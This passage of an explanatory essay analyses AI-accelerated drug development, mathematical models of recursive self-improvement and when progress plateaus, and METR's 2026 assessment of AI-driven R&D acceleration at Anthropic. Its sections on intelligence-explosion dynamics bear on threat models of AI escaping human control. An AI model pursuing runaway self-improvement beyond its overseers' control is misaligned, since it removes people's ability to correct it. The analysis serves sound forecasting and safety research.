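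| Automated laboratory: 2 months a round instead of 3 | 0 | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Earlier trial endpoint: 2 years of trials instead of 5 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Together, these changes make the programme almost four times faster. The largest saving comes from the trials, which faster thinking doesn't touch.

### Better experiments and automated laboratories

Choosing better experiments saves time because each unnecessary round takes three months. An AI that understood the disease well might start with a molecule that human chemists would have reached only in the ninth round. Experiments would then delay progress less, even though each round would still take three months. Better choices could also lead to more discoveries, since a laboratory that wastes fewer experiments can test more unusual ideas.

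How many rounds of experiments AI can save depends on how well it can predict which molecules will work. The results on gene perturbations suggest that models can't yet predict many cellular responses much better than simple rules can.

Automated laboratories shorten a round of experiments by working at night and removing delays between steps, but cells still need time to grow. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day under good conditions, so growing one cell into a million takes about 20 days. Automation would mainly help by making experiments cheaper and more consistent. Greater consistency would also ease the limit on prediction, because models would have less noisy data to train on.

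Robots aren't ready to take over most laboratory work. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that they are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let AI operate physical devices safely, but people still do all the lab work in its biology programme.

### Running many experiments at once

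Running experiments in parallel can greatly increase how much a laboratory learns in the same time, although it doesn't shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another. Biologists already run experiments this way. One genetic screen used to test GEARS covered 1,543 different gene changes and measured more than 170,000 cells. Results on this scale would help models predict how cells respond, and they give AI more data to search for discoveries.

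But parallel work can't cover everything. The 19,264 genes in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' main dataset form about 186 million pairs. Testing every pair would take more than 120,000 screens of 1,543 changes each, and biologists would have to repeat the work for other cell types, so they will still need a way to guess which combinations matter.

The same distinction applies to drugs. A hundred programmes running side by side could produce many more drugs, but each would still take years. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials proves to work. If AI raised that to five in ten by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs, even if patients responded no faster. Amodei can therefore accept a fixed delay for each drug and still expect a transformation within a decade.

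### Shorter trials and substitute endpoints

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. A standard rule for a trial with two equal groups gives the number of patients needed in each as roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the average benefit and σ is how much results vary between patients. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual statistical standard. If the benefit is a tenth of the variation, the trial needs about 3,200 patients in all. If it is half the variation, 128 are enough. At 40 new patients a month, recruitment would take 80 months for the weaker drug and just over three for the stronger one.

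Better drugs could shorten trials considerably, and finding them depends on prediction and discovery. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says were approved in nine months and could arguably have been approved in two. But infections happen quickly, so researchers soon knew who had fallen ill. A trial that has to show five-year survival must still follow the last patient to join for five years, however good the drug is.

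Researchers can shorten that wait by using a substitute endpoint, a measure that changes sooner than survival and should predict it, such as tumour size. This saved three years in the imaginary programme. Substitute endpoints matter even more for drugs against ageing, where waiting for the real outcome could take decades. Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal tests, cell tests or simulations for this purpose.

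A substitute measure can improve while the patient doesn't. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. In the late 1980s, a large American trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs had increased them. AI can suggest a better substitute, but regulators can't safely rely on it until someone has compared it with what eventually happens to patients. For a treatment meant to add 20 years of healthy life, the first convincing comparison could take many years, unless it can be made with data from people whom doctors have already followed for decades.

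## How self-improvement changes when a plateau arrives

AI can do AI research, so progress in the field can speed up further progress, whereas a new cancer drug doesn't make the next cancer trial any faster. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. But good ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. The balance between these two effects largely determines whether progress speeds up or fades after AI takes over the research, and therefore how long AI takes to reach any ceiling.

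### A model of the feedback

The economist Charles Jones published a simple equation for research in 1995, and several recent models of AI self-improvement build on it. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast each time A doubles.

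A company with human researchers can offset the growing difficulty by hiring. Growth stays steady if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of software efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research, r. (The usual definition counts cumulative effort, but cumulative and current effort double together when both grow steadily.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. If A starts at 1 and g is the growth rate at that moment, the equation becomes

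$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it crosses 1 at the same point.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that requires 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second and third doublings require only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the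 workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

### Slowing down without a ceiling

When r is below 1, a curve can eventually look flat even though this equation sets no limit on A. The table shows a case where λ − β is −0.2 and software efficiency initially doubles in one month.

| Software efficiency | Time since the start | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 month |
| 10² | 11 months | 2.5 months |
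| 10⁴ | 3.2 years | 6.3 months |
| 10⁶ | 8.9 years | 16 months |
| 10¹³ | 239 years | 33 years |

In the ninth year, software would be improving at about a sixteenth of its original pace. An observer might conclude that it was close to a ceiling, even though it could still improve without limit. Adding resources would test that conclusion. Ten times as many chips would speed up research again if ideas had merely become harder to find, but would achieve almost nothing if the software were nearly as good as it could be.

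A slowdown of this kind can still involve a lot of progress. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with a year of today's progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The case assumes no new chips and starts with AI that can already do research unaided.

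### A ceiling at a hundredfold or ten trillionfold

Now add a ceiling K. If growth follows the equation until A reaches K, the time it takes is

$$t(K) = \frac{1-K^{-(\lambda-\beta)}}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g}$$

or ln(K)/g when λ and β are equal. The next table compares a ceiling two orders of magnitude above the starting point with one 13 orders of magnitude above it. The times in brackets assume that the first doubling would take one month at the initial growth rate.

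| λ − β | Time to reach 10² | Time to reach 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (accelerating) | 3.0/g (4.3 months) | 5.0/g (7.2 months) |
| 0 (exponential) | 4.6/g (6.6 months) | 29.9/g (3.6 years) |
| −0.2 (slowing) | 7.6/g (10.9 months) | about 1,985/g (239 years) |

Raising the ceiling, K, by 11 orders of magnitude delays the plateau by less than three months if growth accelerates, by about three years if it is exponential, and by more than two centuries if it slows. If growth accelerates, the date of the plateau is therefore a very poor guide to its height. Predicting how capable AI will become then requires knowing K, which depends on how much software can still improve.

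Acceleration is also not evidence that the ceiling is far away. In the accelerating case, AI reaches the low ceiling in about four months, compared with nearly seven under exponential growth. For the first few months, an observer would see the same curve whether progress was about to stop at 10² or continue to 10¹³.

These different outcomes come from small differences in r. With no crowding (λ = 1), the three rows of the table correspond to r values of 1.25, 1 and 0.83. A forecaster would have to measure r to within about 20% to know which row applied.

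### How quickly one generation can follow another

The accelerating case becomes implausible towards the end. Just below 10¹³, software efficiency would be doubling about every two hours, and nobody knows how to design, train and test a large model in that time. The equation allows such speeds because it treats each improvement as speeding up research immediately.

Ord replaces this with a model in which AI improves in separate steps. He calls the time each step takes the generation time, and shows that it largely determines how explosive growth can be. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double computing speed in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Growth of this kind, of which hyperbolic growth is the best-known example,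 approaches a vertical line on a graph at a fixed date. Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, only a finite number of steps fit before any given date, so growth can be very fast but never reaches infinity.

He thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops are short, since an AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work. But that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

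If each generation also multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects capability to grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then faster than exponentially as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, he expects growth to become exponential again at a much faster rate, then slow into an S-curve as capability approaches a ceiling.

If there is a minimum generation time, the date of the plateau depends more on the height of the ceiling. In the accelerating case above, the doubling time falls to about 12 days by the time A reaches 10². If it couldn't fall further, going from there to 10¹³ would take over 14 months instead of less than three, and the higher plateau would arrive after about 19 months instead of seven. That is still much sooner than with exponential growth at the original rate, which would take 3.6 years.

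Forethought expects long training runs to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because companies can use some of each efficiency gain to train faster. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use a factor of ten to train a more powerful model and a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days. Repeating this would keep shortening the runs. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way, but expects them to reach a minimum in each kind of loop.

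### Estimates of r

Forethought bases its estimates of r mostly on the record of research done by people. It relies heavily on work by Epoch AI, which compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The median estimate of r was 1.4.

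| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the least reliable. In one large survey, the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on problems with a lot of data. Forethought divides this by 7%, a rough estimate of the yearly growth in research effort based on American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and warns readers not to put much weight on the result. A preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

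Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate of r. Epoch's figures leave out the gains from improvements made after training, such as giving a model better tools, and better training methods multiply those gains. The figures also include only software that does the same thing with less compute, not software that lets AI do something new. Accounting for either omission could as much as double r, so their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4.

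The next adjustment lowers the estimate, because researchers in all of these fields had more computing power every year. Some of the progress attributed to their ideas may have come from running more and larger experiments. Reaching new scales also gave them new easy ideas to find. On a fixed set of chips, both advantages disappear. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could partly make up for this by designing better experiments and learning more from small ones, but they still cut their estimate to about 0.5 to 2.

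The pace of improvement varies widely across that range. With no crowding and an initial doubling time of one month, a hundredfold improvement takes less than three months if r is 2 and about 12 years if r is 0.5. The evidence therefore makes acceleration plausible but doesn't show that it is likely, and Eth and Davidson say they can't be confident either way.

Eth and Davidson's estimate of r also applies only to the early stages. At the limit of what software can do on fixed hardware, r must be zero, because more research would no longer help. They see no reason to think this limit is just above the level of the first AI systems that can do research unaided. But if it is, r might already be below 1 when those systems arrive.

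### Difficulty that rises near a frontier

A model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes how the feedback could weaken along the way. Burtsev, a mathematician in London, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. His reproduction number for AI research is

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

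Here a is how much research productivity could rise as AI improves, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how fast research gets harder. If the reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. If capability is the logarithm of A in the earlier model, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so the reproduction number is the same as r.

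Burtsev lets the difficulty of research rise with capability, whereas β was constant. He measures capability x on a scale where today's AI is at 0 and the frontier of the current approach is at 1, and sets the difficulty to σ = 2/(1 − x). σ is therefore twice its starting value at x = 0.5 and ten times its starting value at x = 0.9. As x approaches 1, σ grows without limit, so feedback of any finite strength eventually falls below the threshold.

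He ran the model with several feedback strengths, keeping the frontier in the same place. He labels 0.5 on the scale artificial general intelligence and 0.8 superintelligence. The last column below follows from his formula.

| Feedback strength a | Years to reach 0.5 | Years to reach 0.8 | Where amplification ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | never begins |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | never begins |
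| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.87 |

Even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings the higher mark forward by 22 years. The strongest feedback brings it forward by 91 years and shortens the gap between the two marks from 72 years to less than six months. In every run, the frontier eventually stops progress at the same level, so feedback affects the plateau's timing but not its height.

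The years in the table aren't forecasts. Burtsev chose the speed of progress without feedback so that AI would reach 0.5 in 2050, in line with expert surveys, and he had no direct measurements of how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder. The model does show that a period of self-amplifying progress can end well short of the frontier, after which capability still rises, but more slowly.

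He also stresses that the frontier is specific to one research approach. A new kind of model or training method could move it outward and restart the amplification. Progress might then come in bursts separated by slow stretches, which observers at the time could easily mistake for a lasting plateau. Several companies can also together sustain a loop that none could sustain alone, if each one's improvements make the others more productive.

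### Whether the loop is strong enough today

The loop that all of these models describe is not yet complete, because people still do much of the research. Doubling software efficiency therefore doesn't double research effort. Suppose instead that research effort, R, grows as A^φ, where A is software efficiency and φ is 1 when AI does all the work and more efficient software means more AI researchers. With fixed resources, growth then accelerates only if r × φ is above 1.

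Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate both r and φ in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, though they use different symbols. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume that research effort has tripled too. They use the ECI to estimate φ. Past data suggest that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With these values, the loop sustains itself only if each ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report.

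The loop is therefore about three fifths as strong as it needs to be. If companies stopped adding people and chips today, progress would slow. But Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Their result depends heavily on how fast software is improving, and they list several competing estimates. The table shows what each estimate would imply if they kept their other values the same.

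| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop (needs to exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% | 0.22 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The tenfold estimate, which includes improvements after pretraining, would mean that the loop is already strong enough. The two lowest estimates cover only pretraining. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower r. They quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

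The 9% figure is just as uncertain. If AI made researchers four times as productive over a rise of 15 ECI points, each point would add about 9%. If it made them only twice as productive, each point would add less than 5%. Surveys have produced both fourfold and twofold estimates. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's engineers plausibly means individual researchers have sped up more than twofold, but that still leaves a wide range.

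φ could rise quickly once people are no longer part of the self-improvement loop. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson estimated in an earlier report that AI would take a median of 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. So a loop that is too weak today might be strong enough a few years later, if r hasn't fallen by then.

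### Growth spurts

Acceleration can also begin and then stop because AI improves only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two steps that both use computing power, where AI can make only one of them more efficient. If each step initially uses half the computing power, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of two. Progress would speed up at first, then stall at that level until AI learned to improve the other step.

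Some steps also have little room to improve, for example when the code already uses much of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. A few months of rapid improvement in easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence that the whole loop was accelerating.

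Progress could keep accelerating in a narrow set of abilities while most useful ones levelled off, because self-improvement needs only the abilities that improve AI software. These may not carry over to law, management or medicine, and one possible reason is a shortage of training data. Automatic checks provide plenty of training material in mathematics and programming, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that learning efficiently from small amounts of data will probably require new methods. The wider plateau would end if AI researchers found such methods. Otherwise, AI could far surpass people at AI research and still be ordinary at much else.

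### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He thinks the evidence points the other way, because good ideas get harder to find in nearly every field economists have studied. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The part of the process that improves most slowly can also hold back overall progress.

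The chip example supports Thorstad's claim about difficulty but not his conclusion about feedback. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, so r was around 5. Forethought gives similar values of r for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for the chips used in AI, though it suspects that both are somewhat too high. Ideas became much harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still produced several doublings of performance. Chip progress didn't become hyperbolic, because people did the research and faster chips didn't produce more chip designers.

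Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. The estimates of r come from periods when researchers, computing power and data all grew together, and a loop that increases only the number of researchers may have a much lower r. Forethought cut the range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to try to allow for this, but nobody has measured how large the cut should be.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a sceptical conclusion from more recent data. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this would prevent acceleration only if the difficulty grew faster than the amount of research better AI could do.

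Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman at work that computers can check, and eventually to do AI research autonomously, but thinks runaway growth would need a major conceptual breakthrough. In his view, full autonomy wouldn't remove the diminishing returns, because improving AI gets harder at every step of the loop.

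This shortfall is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. Their central figures imply that the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger. If their other values are kept the same, Naam's figure would mean that each ECI point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 15 points, that would make researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, close to the lowest survey results and far below the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Naam's estimate is possible, but at the pessimistic end of the evidence.

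Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones, and that the benefit shrinks quickly as the number of agents grows. In the feedback model, λ could therefore be well below 1. If it were 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers would speed up progress by only 23%, and growth would accelerate only if β were below 0.3.

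### Replies to the sceptics

One answer to the crowding argument is that better software doesn't have to mean more agents. A company can use the same gain to make each agent think faster or to train a more capable model. Ord points out that models in which A represents only efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, so they leave out the option of making AI smarter, which AI researchers could choose when it worked better. He therefore regards these models as something of a lower bound on what might happen. This answer is weaker if each further advance is also much harder for the smarter AI models.

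The models also hold hardware fixed, whereas AI companies use revenue and investment to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this creates further loops, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for training and experiments. These loops are slower, but they add to the effect of better software, so acceleration could continue even if software research by itself had an r somewhat below 1.

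Another reply is that the loop's present strength is a poor guide to its future strength. According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in a few years. His reason is that both fields reward persistence and contain many easy gains that nobody has had time to collect. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits this view, although Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster. And if Patel is right about the easy gains, AI would also use them up, so progress might speed up only temporarily.

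Another objection is that whether returns look steeply diminishing depends on the scale used, which affects Naam's arguments as well as Thorstad's. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 ECI points, whatever the starting level. A chart of ECI points against compute on a linear scale therefore flattens quickly. Starting from one unit of compute, the first 15 points take nine more units and the next 15 take 90. But Naam cites a rule of thumb that 15 points correspond to three doublings of the time horizon, so ten times the compute would make the horizon eight times as long. For the same models and data, a chart of the time horizon against compute would be almost a straight line.

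Both charts are correct, but neither measures how much research an AI system can do. Thorstad's chess example has the same problem. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in Elo points, but Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. Naam's comparison of the intelligence gained from a hundred or a billion agents also depends on the units, because a small gain on a logarithmic scale can mean a large increase in the work done.

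The complaint is less of a problem for a direct estimate of the loop's strength, which measures how much extra research better software makes possible and how much that research improves the software further. Cunningham and colleagues note that the units of capability in the middle cancel out, so changing the capability axis can't turn a weak loop into a strong one. Whether Naam's factor of 5 to 10 is right therefore depends on the measurements behind it.

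Better measurements would still not settle how far an acceleration would go. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth equation, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth in that range. Companies could, however, show whether the self-improvement loop is getting stronger from one generation of models to the next. For this purpose, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI models, having found almost no public data on it.

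## What automated AI research has achieved and what holds it back

In late 2026 METR tried to measure, from inside Anthropic, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. But people still ran the research, and agents that attempted open-ended research by themselves have done much worse.

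### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

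The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026.

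The interval covers the statistical noise in one way of analysing the data, but other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores understate how fast it was improving then. If its true earlier rate was 36% higher than the scores suggest, that alone would lower the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. After weighing all this, most of the METR staff on the project settled on about 2, and said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

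METR says this range may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and the speed-up may be smaller in messier work. It may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a model had become. METR also notes that the benchmarks are close to saturation.

METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. If that is right, progress at Anthropic is unlikely to plateau before late 2027. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

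Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the cuts. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

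METR also disclosed possible sources of bias. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Readers of the public version have to trust METR to an unusual degree, though none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

### Why Anthropic had reported less than a doubling

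Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that it hadn't reached this threshold, and in September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration. The numbers underlying METR's estimate two months later were close to Anthropic's, although the estimate seems to contradict the company's finding.

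According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic estimated in the private version of its August report that AI was speeding up research by a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR worked through the same figures and found that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the public version, Anthropic said only that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

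| Date (2026) | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 times |
| August | Private version of that report | Just below 2 times |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| 5 November | METR | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
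| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

Timing explains part of the gap. Anthropic's August report covered models from mid-July, while METR could also use scores from models that finished training in the following three months. It takes several data points to establish that a line's slope has changed, so the standard of a "sustained" change was hard to meet in September.

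The two assessments may also have counted different things. METR's factor of two covers all causes, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's overall pace could therefore have doubled even though AI alone had not yet doubled it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reversal in November adds little evidence about whether they had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based its new decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current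 models.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress, and only faster growth would accelerate it. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

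The timing supports the idea that something other than automated research started the faster rise in scores, which began around October 2025. By Anthropic's count, Claude was still leading less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026. AI could already have been helping people with research by then, but METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is for October 2026, after AI had taken on far more of the work.

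Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. His objection concerns the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, which is separate from the power used to train the finished model. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more of it, because otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

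$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

L is research labour, from people and AI together, and C is the computing power for experiments. If both double, progress is twice as fast. If only L doubles, progress is 1.46 times as fast, so labour alone explains a little under half of the added speed.

If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI helped cause the rest of the speed-up. The speed-up still needed those chips, though, and that affects when progress will level off. Better software can multiply the number of automated researchers within days, but experiments at that scale also need more hardware, which takes factories and money.

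The formula also gives reason to doubt what employees say about their productivity. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If C stayed the same, 12 times the labour would make progress almost four times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take only about 3.5 times the labour.

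Part of the difference probably comes from the surveys. In May, METR (2026) warned in a report on its own survey of AI use that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The same month, it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026). People may also be 12 times faster at tasks they would never have bothered with before, which adds little to the finished model.

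### What agents achieve without people

Whether progress levels off early or late depends on whether AI can do research without human help, which none of these figures measures. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

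Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the rise is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Amdahl's law shows why a share of 26% can't by itself explain a doubling. If the index measures shares of working time and Claude does its part instantly, the remaining 74% still takes as long as before, so the whole job is done only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would have to do the rest of the work about 1.5 times as fast, presumably with AI's help.

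The index's two points can support very different forecasts. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches half of all research in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-curve through the same points reaches half in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The last few per cent may be much harder than the first 26, because a company naturally hands over the easiest work first.

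According to OpenAI's figures from September, its agents needed human intervention in more than half of their successes on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate that includes these tasks therefore overstates what the agents could do without human help. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of work, and the time the agents save depends heavily on which it is.

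Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested unaided research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't recall the answers from their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

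Two cases can't establish a success rate. If the judges would accept half of all such attempts, two rejections in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. The judges had also spent months on their own approach to the question and may have been hard to please. The result is useful because it shows where the agents failed. They could write the code and run the experiments, the part of research most like the tasks in METR's benchmarks, but they did not produce research that specialists would accept.

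### Research judgement

The missing skill is often called research judgement or research taste. It includes choosing a question worth asking, noticing that a surprising result comes from a bug, and abandoning an idea before it uses up a month of computing power. Automatic checks for these choices are rare, because nobody knows what would have happened if the researcher had chosen differently.

Anthropic compared the next steps that models proposed in research projects with the steps human researchers took. When the human had gone astray, the share of model proposals judged better rose from 51% to 64% with newer models. The share was only about 20% when the human had made a strong move.

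These numbers are easy to misread because the cases are grouped by how well the human did. If two researchers were equally skilled, one would win perhaps 20% of the cases where the other did very well and about 80% of those where the other did equally badly. The models won only 64% of the cases where the researchers did badly, which suggests that the models' judgement was still somewhat worse, provided the researchers' results were equally extreme in both groups.

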